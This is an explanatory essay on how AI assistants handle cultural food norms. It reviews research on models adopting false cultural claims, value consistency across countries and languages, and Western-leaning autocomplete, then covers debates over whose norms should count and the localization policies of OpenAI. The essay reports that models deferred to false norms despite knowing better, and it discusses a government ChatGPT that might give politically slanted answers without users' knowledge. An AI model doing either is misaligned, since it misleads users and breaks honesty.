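The CultureLens models followed a norm well when the prompt stated it, but they did much the same with false norms. When Arif and colleagues gave them a false norm, such as that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately, the share of written advice that matched the real norm fell to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen, lower than when the prompt gave no cultural information.

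A model could answer wrongly because it never learned the norm or because the false claim overrode what it had learned. To tell these apart, the researchers looked at scenarios that a model had answered correctly when told only the country. When they added the false norm, Llama gave the right advice in only 25.5% of these scenarios and Gemma in 17.6%. When they then blocked the internal connections through which a model draws on the words of the false norm as it writes, the figures rose to 88.9% and 85.7%, so the models still had most of the knowledge when they gave the wrong advice.

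The advice depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false claim. The table shows the percentage of advice that still matched the real norm in a sample of scenarios where the claim's wording stayed the same and only the source or comment that came with it changed.

| Presentation of the false norm | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited to a guide to local customs | 5.0% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
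| No source given | 48.0% | 15.2% | 18.0% |
| Presented as hearsay | 86.0% | 45.0% | 30.5% |
| User adds a doubt about it | 91.0% | 59.5% | 43.2% |

Qwen seems to resist false claims about norms until they come from a respectable source. This is a serious weakness for an assistant that searches the web, because a mistaken travel guide looks much like an accurate one. Naming the country in the prompt did not help the models reject false norms, and Llama and Gemma accepted them more often when it was named.

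Teaching the models more about each country made the problem worse. After training on correct advice for named countries, they gave better advice when the prompt contained only the country, but resisted false norms in only 4 to 15% of cases. Adding examples of false claims and corrections to the training raised this to between 85% and 92%, with similar results for countries left out of the training. However, the models also followed true norms 5 to 7 percentage points less often than before any training.

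Models are sometimes wrong to resist a user's claim. Arif and colleagues treated the Cultural Atlas as the truth about each country, and they acknowledge that a model trained to resist could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. A sensible assistant would believe a woman in Jakarta who says that her family opens presents straight away, because she knows her family's habits better than the writers of any website. It would be more sceptical if she claimed that all Indonesians did the same. The test does not measure whether models can make that distinction. It also covers only fairly small models, and larger ones may resist false norms more often.

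### The same advice in twelve countries

Some advice may stay the same because a developer wants it to. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) examined this possibility in Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. Anthropic trains its models on a written set of principles it calls a constitution. The study used 55 World Values Survey questions whose answers differ widely between countries, on subjects such as homosexuality, the role of women, religion and military rule.

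Claude answered each survey question directly five times. Pourdavood also rewrote each one as a request for advice. For example, the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose 19-year-old son had just come out as gay and whose relatives disagreed about how to respond. Some versions began with a sentence saying that the user was writing from one of 12 countries, including Sweden, Japan, Nigeria and Egypt. Another copy of Claude then scored the advice on the original survey scale.

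The country made almost no difference to the position Claude took. The average shift was 0.108 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Claude nearly always leaned towards one side or recommended it outright, and left the matter to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5% of cases.

That average may understate the changes, because the survey's scales run in different directions. If Claude became more traditional on every question, its score would rise on some scales and fall on others, and the changes could partly cancel out. Counting the changes avoids this problem. Pourdavood could compare 545 combinations of question and country with survey data, and the coded position did not change in 75% of them. Where it did change, it moved towards the country's average 60% of the time.

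Still, the sentence about the country was a weak cue because it gave users' location but not their beliefs. The parent in the example might have been writing because he disagreed with his neighbours. The coding could also miss useful changes in the advice. If Claude told a parent in Egypt to support his son but warned him about legal risks there, the response might get the same score on a scale of whether homosexuality is justifiable as one without the warning.

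Pourdavood claims that Claude holds positions "that no human population holds". On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's direct answer lay outside the range of the 90 national averages. But an average combines the answers of many people who disagree, so it rarely reaches either end of the scale. National averages for the justifiability of homosexuality ran from 1.12 to 9.02 on a scale from 1 to 10. Claude's answer of 10 fell outside that range, but so would the answer of any person, in any country, who chose 1 or 10.

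The problem is worse for questions with only two answers. Whether people would object to drug addicts as neighbours was scored 1 or 2, and the national averages ran from 1.01 to 1.64, so every individual answer fell outside the range. A fairer comparison would count how many respondents gave a set of answers like Claude's. There may be few, since Claude's answers were consistently at the liberal end, but the study doesn't include that count.

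There is better evidence that Claude's answers resemble those of some countries more than others. Across the questions, its answers correlated at 0.86 with the averages for Germany and 0.28 with those for Libya, and the United States ranked only 14th.

The study also does not show that the constitution caused this pattern. Showing that would require comparing Claude with a model trained the same way except for the constitution. Pourdavood compared it only with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, and the close match between the two could come from their shared data or other parts of their training. Pourdavood acknowledges that the constitution may not be the only cause.

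The study covered six subject areas, none of them food. A model that gives the same advice about military coups in every country might still leave pork off a menu in Karachi, and many people would want it to do both.

### Warmer in Hindi, stricter in Russian

Researchers can study what models write to real users instead of their answers to invented test questions. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on 20 languages and three models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

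Claude itself labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each response expressed. The researchers then used which values tended to appear together to reduce the list to four scales. These contrast warmth with rigour, deference with caution, depth with brevity, and openness about uncertainty with simply completing the task. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, to avoid comparing, say, poems in one language with tax questions in another.

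Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more humour and affirmed users' ideas more often. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Two people who asked about the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, could therefore come away with different ideas of how good it was.

These tendencies are modest. The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, so differences between languages along those scales can account for at most 15% of it. Anthropic reports that the averages for different models are no more than 0.24 standard deviations from the overall mean, and describes these differences as small compared with the variation between conversations. A user would probably not notice such a difference in a single reply, though it could add up over millions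 of conversations.

The finding is compatible with Pourdavood's, because an assistant can encourage a user warmly in Arabic and drily in English while recommending the same thing. Pourdavood also found that Claude adjusted its tone somewhat more than its position. But the two studies used different models, and one varied the language while the other varied the country.

Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. Its training data has more text in some languages than in others, and the kinds of writing differ too. The company also isn't yet sure how much of the variation is desirable. Extra warmth in Hindi might suit how people talk in that language, or Hindi speakers might be getting less candid criticism. Labels on Claude's replies cannot settle this, because they do not record what users wanted or whether the advice served them well.

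### Pizza, sushi and biryani

Defaults can also affect what users write themselves. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. About half of them saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key.

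The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. The researchers had checked beforehand that it would switch to Indian suggestions once the text contained something Indian. The model had the relevant knowledge, but Indian participants had to supply the context before its suggestions were useful to them.

The researchers measured how similar the texts were by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A simple program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The emails were not about food or festivals, so the suggestions had probably changed how people wrote as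 well as what they mentioned.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether writers in both countries were converging on a bland style that belonged to neither. They compared texts written with suggestions in one country with texts written without them in the other. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to ordinary American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to ordinary Indian writing by 0.12. The movement was therefore mostly towards American style, but both effects are small. The statistical tests also overstate how certain these effects are, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent when all the texts came from 118 people.

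Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task, compared with 19% for Americans, and more often changed what they had accepted. Both groups finished sooner with suggestions, but the Indian participants gained less speed from each one they accepted.

There is little evidence that anyone's taste in food changed. Three of the 36 Indians who wrote with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 who wrote without them. If the suggestions had no effect, all three people who chose sushi would still land in the larger group by chance about one time in five.

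The descriptions of Indian food show more clearly what may be lost, although the researchers selected them as illustrations. One participant who wrote without suggestions liked to make chicken biryani with nutmeg, in the style of Malabar on India's south-west coast, and eat it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another accepted a suggestion that praised biryani for its "rich flavors and spices", a phrase that could apply equally well to many other dishes.

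## Whose norms should count

Even if developers fixed all of these failures, and an assistant could recall every society's food rules and recognize when each one applies, it would still have to choose when people who share a table or a country disagree. Hindus and Christians in the same Indian city, for example, may disagree about beef. Better surveys would measure each group's views more precisely, but they wouldn't settle which group's views the assistant should follow.

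### From disagreement to relativism

Many people who learn how much food rules vary conclude that no society's rules are better than any other's. In *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986), the American philosopher James Rachels argued that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise is about what people believe and the conclusion is about what is right. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat, but nobody infers from this that the earth has no shape. Rachels argued only that disagreement alone cannot prove there is no correct answer about eating dogs, and did not claim to have proved that there is one.

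He also thought that societies disagree about values less than they seem to. In his example, people in a poor society refuse to eat cows because they believe that human souls may live on in them. They agree with everyone else that it is wrong to eat one's grandmother, and disagree only about whether her soul could be in a cow. Turiel's defenders made the same argument about the widow's fish, and it has the same weakness, since the belief may have come after the rule. Many Hindus would also give other reasons for revering cows, such as gratitude for their milk. And a diner in Hanoi and a dog owner in Philadelphia could agree on every fact about what dogs feel and how butchers kill them, and still disagree about eating one.

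Rachels pointed out that if a society's code decided what was right for its members, as the opposite view holds, anyone who opposed the code would be wrong by definition. That would include the Indians who campaigned against untouchability while most of their neighbours accepted it.

David Wong, a philosopher at Duke University, has a better argument for relativism. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he starts from the premise that moralities help people cooperate and guide them towards lives worth living. Human nature limits which codes can do this. A code that let people kill their neighbours at will would fail, and so would one that people accepted only because their rulers had deceived them. But more than one code can succeed, because people can rank goods such as community and individual freedom differently without a mistake of fact or logic. Wong also appeals to moral ambivalence, his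 term for the experience of thoughtful people who see how someone equally reasonable could choose differently, and lose confidence that their own ranking is the only correct one.

Rachels's objection does not defeat this argument, because Wong treats disagreement as something a theory of morality has to explain, not as a proof. A critic could still attribute the disagreement to errors that nobody has noticed yet. But even if Wong is right, his theory doesn't settle what an assistant should do. A ban on eating dogs and a ban on eating cows could both belong to adequate moralities, and people who hold the two moralities may still eat together. Relativism also doesn't imply that everyone should respect every society's norms, because that advice is itself a norm that some societies reject.

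### The developer, the majority and the user

The simplest arrangement is for the company that builds an assistant to choose its norms. The argument for this is that an assistant needs defaults before anyone uses it, only the developer can set them, and outsiders can hold the developer to account if it publishes them. OpenAI defends this arrangement in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The document gives staff a shared framework for training and testing, and gives the public something definite to criticise. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) favours public deliberation but also regards developers' early design choices as key.

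All three premises may be true, but being able to choose for everyone does not give a company the right to do so. Iason Gabriel makes the most general form of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Even if a developer had found the true moral theory, it could not convince everybody by evidence and reason alone, because reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value. Building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. Gabriel therefore asks which principles people could accept as fair, rather than which are true. OpenAI concedes much of this in *Collective alignment* (2025), which begins, "No single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave".

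Another option is to follow the majority of all users. If every user counts equally and no norm will please them all, choosing the norm most of them prefer leaves the fewest people with a norm they reject. Gabriel credits a version of this argument to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who defended majority voting partly because it lets more people live under rules they have endorsed.

Sometimes, however, the majority has no consistent preference. Suppose that three equally large groups share a kitchen and rank its possible dinners as follows.

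| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | beef | pork | vegetables |
| B | pork | vegetables | beef |
| C | vegetables | beef | pork |

Groups A and C prefer beef to pork, A and B prefer pork to vegetables, and B and C prefer vegetables to beef. Whatever the cook serves, two thirds of the diners would have preferred one particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Gabriel notes that later theorems, beginning with Kenneth Arrow's, show that any rule for consistently combining people's rankings violates at least one condition that seems mild and reasonable.

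Gabriel also objects that people have preferences about how others live. Someone who will never meet a beef-eater may still want nobody to eat beef. If an assistant automatically counts that preference, a majority can restrict what a minority eats at home.

A developer could try to represent everyone's views instead of only the majority's. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. In the earlier example of 100 annotators, such a model would accept eating dog in 22% of its replies. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this mainly for simulating a population, for instance to try out a survey. They warn that the model would express a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and that nobody has settled which population a general assistant should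 match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that inequality already shapes the opinions on record, so copying them can repeat past exclusions. Even with perfect data, the method would not help a host decide what to serve, because serving dog at about one dinner in five is not a compromise between people who eat it and people who don't.

The argument for following the individual user starts from a principle associated with John Stuart Mill, that people may live by their own values unless they harm others. On this view, an assistant works for the person using it, so it should adopt that person's norms within that limit. Sorensen and colleagues defend the technical side of this idea, which they call steerable pluralism. They argue that a model should be able to reflect a given value, tradition or group faithfully when a user asks, because otherwise it is of little use to people who do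 not share its defaults. They acknowledge that somebody must still decide which perspectives to disallow, and that steering by broad labels such as "Hindu" can produce stereotypes.

The main objection is that meals affect more people than the one typing. A host who loves pork can ask for a pork menu, but his Muslim guests have not agreed to his norms. Gabriel raises a less obvious difficulty, taken from the economist Amartya Sen, that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. A widow in Bhubaneswar who asks for recipes without fish would make the same request whether she was living by her deepest convictions or had adapted to a rule she never had the power to refuse.

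### The community, common ground and a public procedure

Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think the search for a single set of human values is a mistake. They assume that people will go on disagreeing however much they learn and discuss. People live together peacefully anyway because they have conventions, norms and institutions for managing their conflicts, and these differ from one setting to the next. Leibo and colleagues conclude that an assistant should aim to behave appropriately in the setting where it acts. They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge quilt out of many colours, rather than to seeing a deep truth more clearly.

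Leibo also worked on the simulated foragers described earlier, and silly rules matter here too. People punish breaches of silly and important rules in much the same way, so someone inside a culture can't easily tell which are which. A developer that keeps only the rules that seem universal may be keeping its own society's rules. Leibo and colleagues would prefer many specialised assistants to a single bland one. The company behind the underlying model would maintain basic safety rules, and other developers would adapt the model to each community.

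Critics replied that this attacks a view few people hold, since many researchers already accept that human values differ and want powerful AI to act only where those values agree. Leibo and colleagues answered that somebody has to judge where values agree, and will do so from within a particular culture. This is a fair reply, but it is also a problem for their own proposal, because the company that maintains the basic safety rules has to make the same judgment. Another critic liked the quilt metaphor but thought that some practices are atrocities even if a community considers them essential to its way of life. Leibo and colleagues deny that every practice is acceptable. They defend condemning war crimes, for example, as a practical way to protect people who have to live together.

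Gabriel sees the appeal of aligning AI with the principles of justice held by the society where it operates. He thinks this can work only up to a point, because an oppressive practice may have wide support. Only "a naive form of cultural relativism" would give whoever governs a territory the right to decide how people use AI there. He adds that groups that each follow their own decent principles may still conflict, and that a global technology is hard to divide by country.

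Gabriel is hopeful about what different traditions share. His argument starts from the premise that it is wrong to impose values on people. People with different religions and philosophies can support the same principle for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. If all of them endorse a principle, nobody is imposing it on anyone. Gabriel's leading candidate is human rights, which writers have justified from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Some supporters believe human life is sacred, while others see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state.

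The most widely shared principles give the least guidance. Almost everyone accepts a right not to suffer violence, but that right does not help anyone choose a menu. Rights to food, education and health care would give an assistant more guidance, but Gabriel notes that they have much less support. People can also agree on a principle's wording but not its meaning. For example, "respect religious beliefs about food" could mean letting people refuse beef or forbidding everyone to eat it. Gabriel cites a review of 84 statements of AI ethics, which found that they agreed on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed greatly over what those principles meant. Companies had written the largest share of the statements, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation.

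The remaining option is a public procedure. People who cannot agree on the right principles may still agree on a fair way to choose them, and a fair process gives even the losers a reason to accept the result. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* favours principles that come out of fair deliberation and that people actively endorse. Gabriel thinks such endorsement would make a principle legitimate, not just justifiable. But someone must first decide who votes and on which questions, and if that decision also needs a vote, the same problem recurs. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices without recognising them as such.

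Gabriel also considers Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most. The test offers some guidance on beef, because a person who might turn out to be a Brahmin, a Muslim or a Dalit (a member of the castes that others treated as untouchable) would have good reason to ensure that nobody had to eat beef and that nobody went to prison for eating it. But a Hindu who believes that cows are sacred could object that the veil hides the most important consideration, and a vegetarian could ask why the people choosing don't also have to consider that they might be cows.

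An assistant could sometimes avoid choosing a source of norms by presenting every reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. This suits a user who asks whether eating dog is wrong better than one who wants a shopping list and has to choose what to buy. Someone also has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and too wide a range produces false balance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give such answers. This makes it easier to produce several perspectives, but it does not settle who decides which are reasonable.

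### Asking a thousand people

Two AI companies have experimented with consulting the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public input on technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* reports that the sample roughly represented American adults by age, gender, income and location. Participants used Polis, an open-source website for large consultations, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They agreed about most statements, though the software sorted them into two groups with different opinions. Anthropic then condensed the results into 75 principles suitable for training a model.

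About half of the concepts and values in this list overlapped with those in Anthropic's own 58 principles. The participants put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. They also asked for acceptance of people of all religions, but only Anthropic's list mentions non-Western people. Four of its principles favour answers that are least likely to offend people from non-Western backgrounds or from poorer and less industrialised countries. The participants were all American, so it is unsurprising that they paid less attention to foreigners than Anthropic's staff did. Even those four principles wouldn't help with the dispute over beef in India, because the people on both sides are non-Western.

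OpenAI recruited more widely for its 2025 survey. Its roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, including India, Kenya, Mexico and Japan, though about a third were in the United States and all had to be able to read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree. They also explained their choices, in their native language if they wished.

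To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the document. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure probably overstates somewhat how well the document matches the participants' views. GPT-5 had already been trained on human preferences, which OpenAI thinks likely influenced how it interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the document.

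OpenAI's staff chose the requests, turned the disagreements into proposals and decided which to adopt. They were less likely to accept changes to more fundamental rules, and they did not check the final proposals with the participants. The exercise was therefore more like market research than an election. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough, and that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

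*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later release from the same survey, contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers, including some that contradict one another. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some criteria called for no moral or religious commentary, while others called for relevant Islamic context or a discussion of male power. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version that removes such disagreements by keeping at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per request. They caution that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. For the Senegal request, it keeps a neutral tone, cited facts, the effects on gender equality and simple analogies, but drops the Islamic context, although most people in Senegal are Muslim.

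### Beef in India and dog meat in South Korea

Legislators in two countries have had to decide about food taboos, which neither survey was about. India's constitution directs the states to take steps towards banning the slaughter of cows and calves. Most have done so, but butchers in Kerala and several north-eastern states sell beef openly. Many Indians also use the word "beef" for buffalo meat, which the laws usually treat more leniently.

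Hindus also disagree among themselves about eating beef. In a Pew Research Center survey of nearly 30,000 Indian adults, published in 2021, 72% of Hindus said that a person who eats beef cannot be a Hindu. Yet some Hindus do eat it, many of them Dalits. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit lawyer who led the drafting of India's constitution, argued in *The Untouchables* (1948) that untouchability began when higher castes shunned people who had gone on eating beef after Brahmins gave it up. Some Dalit activists now eat beef in public as a protest, while other Dalits have given it up to raise their standing. Conflict over beef can be deadly. In 2015 a mob in Uttar Pradesh killed Mohammad Akhlaq, a Muslim, over a rumour that his family had slaughtered a cow and stored the beef.

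South Korea's parliament voted in January 2024 to end the breeding, slaughter, distribution and sale of dogs for food. The law takes full effect on 7 February 2027, after a three-year grace period. *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban* (Ko, 2026) reports that 198 of the 1,537 registered farms were still open on 21 September 2026. They held an estimated 7,600 dogs, down from 468,000 across the country in August 2024. *南韓狗肉禁令倒數 87%養殖場關閉 97%狗被賣出而非獲救* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, describes the vote as unanimous and lists penalties of up to three years in prison for slaughtering dogs for food and up to two for breeding or selling them. The site found no reports of any penalty for eating dog meat.

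The six sources of norms would lead an assistant to different defaults in the two countries.

| Source of norms | Beef in India | Dog meat in South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | An American company would probably treat beef as ordinary food | The same company would probably treat dog as unacceptable |
| The majority of all users | Probably acceptable if the whole world counts, but not if only Indians do | Probably unacceptable in the world and in South Korea |
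| The individual user | A beef curry for a Christian in Kerala, none for a Brahmin in Gujarat | A recipe for anyone who still likes dog stew |
| The community | Depends on whether the community is the state, the religion, the caste or the street | The nation rejects it, but regulars at the remaining restaurants do not |
| What traditions share | Nobody should have to eat beef, but no agreement on whether others may | Cruelty is wrong, but no agreement on whether killing dogs for food is always cruel |
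| A public procedure | Most states restrict slaughter and some do not | Parliament voted to end the trade |

In South Korea, several sources have fairly recently come to agree about dog meat, so a developer could reach a similar default without deciding which one had authority. Teo (2026), in *South Korea’s dog meat restaurants face their final ‘dog days’*, links the old custom to traditional medicine and poverty, and the change to the growing number of people who see dogs as companions. An American developer's default would have been the same before Korean opinion changed, so it matches what most Koreans now think only by luck.

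In India, whether an assistant should treat beef as acceptable depends heavily on whose norms it follows. If it follows the majority of "all users", the answer changes with whom the developer counts as a user. Community norms also depend on which community the developer chooses. In a town where most people avoid beef, a Dalit neighbourhood may have its own norm, and a family there may dissent from it. The individual user's norms are a better guide when that person is cooking alone, but not when they are planning a wedding with guests from several castes.

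Both cases make it hard to say who speaks for a culture. In a survey of 2,000 people released shortly before the Korean vote, nearly 95% said they had not eaten dog meat in the previous year, over 90% did not intend to eat it, and over 80% supported a ban, according to AsiaOne's *In South Korea, some savour last season of legal dog meat* (2026). An assistant that defended dog stew as "Korean culture" would be siding with a small and mostly elderly minority. It would also be repeating a stereotype if it assumed its Korean users ate dog, and most of them have good reason to resent that stereotype.

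People can reject a food without wanting the state to forbid it. In the same figures, up to a fifth of respondents did not support the ban, probably about three times as many as had recently eaten dog. People who eat dog can also be fond of dogs, which Sahlins's ranking of animals by their closeness to people does not account for. Yoo Jin-sam, a 69-year-old customer, told reporters, "I love dogs very much", and said he would like to be able to eat dog again.

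Elected legislators passed both the Korean ban on dog meat and the Indian bans on beef, so a theory that relied only on votes would have to treat them as equally legitimate. One reason to distinguish them is that people of any religion can weigh the suffering of dogs, whereas reverence for cows belongs mainly to Hinduism and some related traditions. But this contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the Indian constitution places its instruction about cows under agriculture and animal husbandry, and a vegetarian could reasonably ask why Korean lawmakers protected dogs but not pigs.

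A better reason concerns who loses under each rule. A ban on dog meat takes a dish from Koreans who eat it and a living from those who trade in it. A ban on beef may do the same to Muslims and Dalits in India, but it also marks them as outsiders, and rumours that people have broken it have led to deaths. People who expect to be on the winning side next time can accept a majority vote more easily than a religious minority or a low-ranking caste that usually loses. This counts against letting a majority's food rule govern everyone, even if the rule was adopted by a fair vote.

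South Koreans who lose out from the dog meat ban also have claims, and the government has recognised some of them. It offers farmers up to 600,000 won (about 545 Singapore dollars) per dog, along with loans and help finding other work. Restaurant owners told Teo that their trade had fallen to about a third of its former level, and that black goat stew had not replaced it. Some business owners are suing for lost income, but local governments say they have no legal basis for paying, according to 서울신문's *‘개 식용 종식법’ 보상 갈등* (2026). In 서울신문's *개고기 금지 전 마지막 복날* (2026), traders in Daegu said that state support was far too small, and some customers objected that the ban violated personal freedom.

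The dogs benefited less than the number of closed farms suggests. 蕃新聞, citing a Korean newspaper's analysis of government data, reports that of about 394,000 dogs on farms that had closed, roughly 381,000 went to slaughter or into the trade and only 623 were adopted. Officials say they cannot seize or buy the animals unless the owners give them up, because Korean law treats dogs as private property.

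## How an assistant should handle cultural differences

An assistant can answer many questions about food rules well without deciding whose norms should count. If a tourist asks whether restaurants in Karachi serve pork, the assistant should give the same factual answer it would give anyone else. Other requests require the assistant to take a side, or at least to act as though it had. Whether a request requires this depends on what the user wants to do with the norm.

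### Describing, advising and endorsing

An assistant describes a norm when it reports who holds it, how strictly, and why. It advises when it helps someone decide what to do among people who hold the norm. It endorses the norm when it says, as its own view, that people should follow it.

Islam forbids pork, and most people in Karachi are Muslims who avoid it, though it is safe to eat if the cook prepares it properly. If a student is writing an essay about Pakistani food, the assistant should describe the local practice by saying that very few people in Karachi eat pork, though some members of religious minorities do. If a Polish engineer has just moved there and wants to cook for his neighbours, the assistant should advise him to leave out pork, check the sausages and desserts for it, and buy his other meat from a halal butcher, who follows Islamic rules of slaughter. Someone who eats pork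 could give him the same advice, because it depends on what the neighbours believe and not on whether they are right.

Another user asks whether eating pork is wrong, which the assistant can't answer from these facts. Saying yes would apply a religious rule to people outside the religion, and saying no would tell Muslims and Jews that they are mistaken about what God requires. The assistant can still help by explaining the reasons people give, including those of vegetarians.

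Some people who live under a norm don't want to follow it. A young man in Karachi who has lost his faith and wants to try bacon might ask how his parents would react if they found out. He needs an honest account of the risks and some ideas for handling them. An assistant that only told him to respect local custom would be endorsing the custom while appearing to advise him.

The wording of an answer doesn't always show which of these an assistant is doing. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a meat-eater who tells a vegetarian friend that he shouldn't eat a dish because it contains meat. The speaker sees nothing wrong with meat and means only that a vegetarian would have to refuse the dish. Delphi's verdict that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee makes sense read this way, but the answer didn't show whose point of view it took. A few extra words, such as "if you keep halal",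 would usually make that clear. Sometimes an answer needs more detail, since Muslim scholars disagree, for example, about whether gelatine from pigs is still forbidden after processing.

### What localization may change

In 2025 OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme, planning ten projects with individual countries or regions in the first phase. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), one of the big questions at the launch was how far the company would customize ChatGPT.

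OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) states that localization may affect ChatGPT's language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". ChatGPT could therefore address a user in Riyadh more formally than one in Rio, but it would have to tell both that well-cooked pork is safe. OpenAI also wants locally relevant AI to reflect "cultural norms and values", which is hard to do through tone alone. Its pilot version for students in Estonia uses the local curriculum and teaching methods as well as the local language. Choosing what to teach or cook does not misstate any fact, so the rule seems to allow an assistant to suggest lentils in Delhi and beef in Dallas.

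The October 2025 Model Spec sets more detailed limits by giving every instruction one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Guidelines have the least authority, and a model may set them aside because of context alone. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Defaults one level up give way only to an explicit instruction. In ChatGPT, localization may override only guidelines, except to comply with the law.

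One of the defaults above that line is to take an objective point of view. For factual questions, OpenAI's models should rely on the best evidence. If a user mentions liking anchovy ice cream, the model should chat and respect the user's taste. For most moral questions, it should present relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the factual stance should change only on explicit instruction, so that users can see the change. The model should therefore not give Hindi and English speakers different facts about beef without their knowledge.

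To apply the rule, a model must first decide whether a remark concerns a fact, a taste or a moral question. "I like dog stew" has the same form as "I like anchovy ice cream". Many of the Philadelphia students in Haidt's study might have treated both as matters of taste, but most of the poorer adults in the same city would not have. People disagree about the classification, yet the model has to make it before it can be neutral about the remark.

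OpenAI's instruction to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance has a similar gap, because it does not specify which population's acceptance counts. The view that nobody should eat beef has a very large following in Gujarat but a small one worldwide. OpenAI also asks for respectful context when a model presents "less mainstream" traditions. Its example is the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why communities value these councils and mentions human rights criticisms, while a bad one says that modern courts should replace them. This advice is sensible, but calling a jirga "less mainstream" takes the perspective of someone who lives elsewhere.

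OpenAI acknowledges that people may object when a model stays neutral about something they consider wrong. It also describes the Model Spec as a target that its models do not yet fully meet. In tests it published in March 2026, OpenAI found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole document, so they don't show how well the models keep to the limits on localization. OpenAI has since released newer models. It updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but the changes it announced in its *Model Release Notes* mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and models' limitations, and did not include localization.

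### A ChatGPT for the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is a hard test of these rules. On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working with G42, an AI conglomerate, on a version for the Emirati government. G42's chairman is the Emirati president's brother and the country's national security adviser. The new version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the government hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line.

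The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with changes only where Emirati law prohibits content. OpenAI's rules require the model to tell users in each affected reply what type of information it has left out and why.

The version for the government could face fewer limits on localization. OpenAI applies these limits to its own consumer products but only encourages outside developers, and organizations that subscribe to ChatGPT, to follow them. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer instructs a model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the user may not know about the instruction. If OpenAI treated a ministry as a developer or a subscribing organization, the ministry's staff could receive politically slanted answers while the public version stayed neutral.

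Dialect and etiquette come from the people who use them, a political line comes from the government, and food rules can come from either. In the Emirates, for example, most residents are foreigners, including many Indians, Filipinos and Europeans, and some supermarkets sell pork in separate sections for non-Muslims. If officials asked for an assistant that would not give bacon recipes, the request would be stricter than the law and would ignore what many residents eat, even if officials called it respect for local culture.

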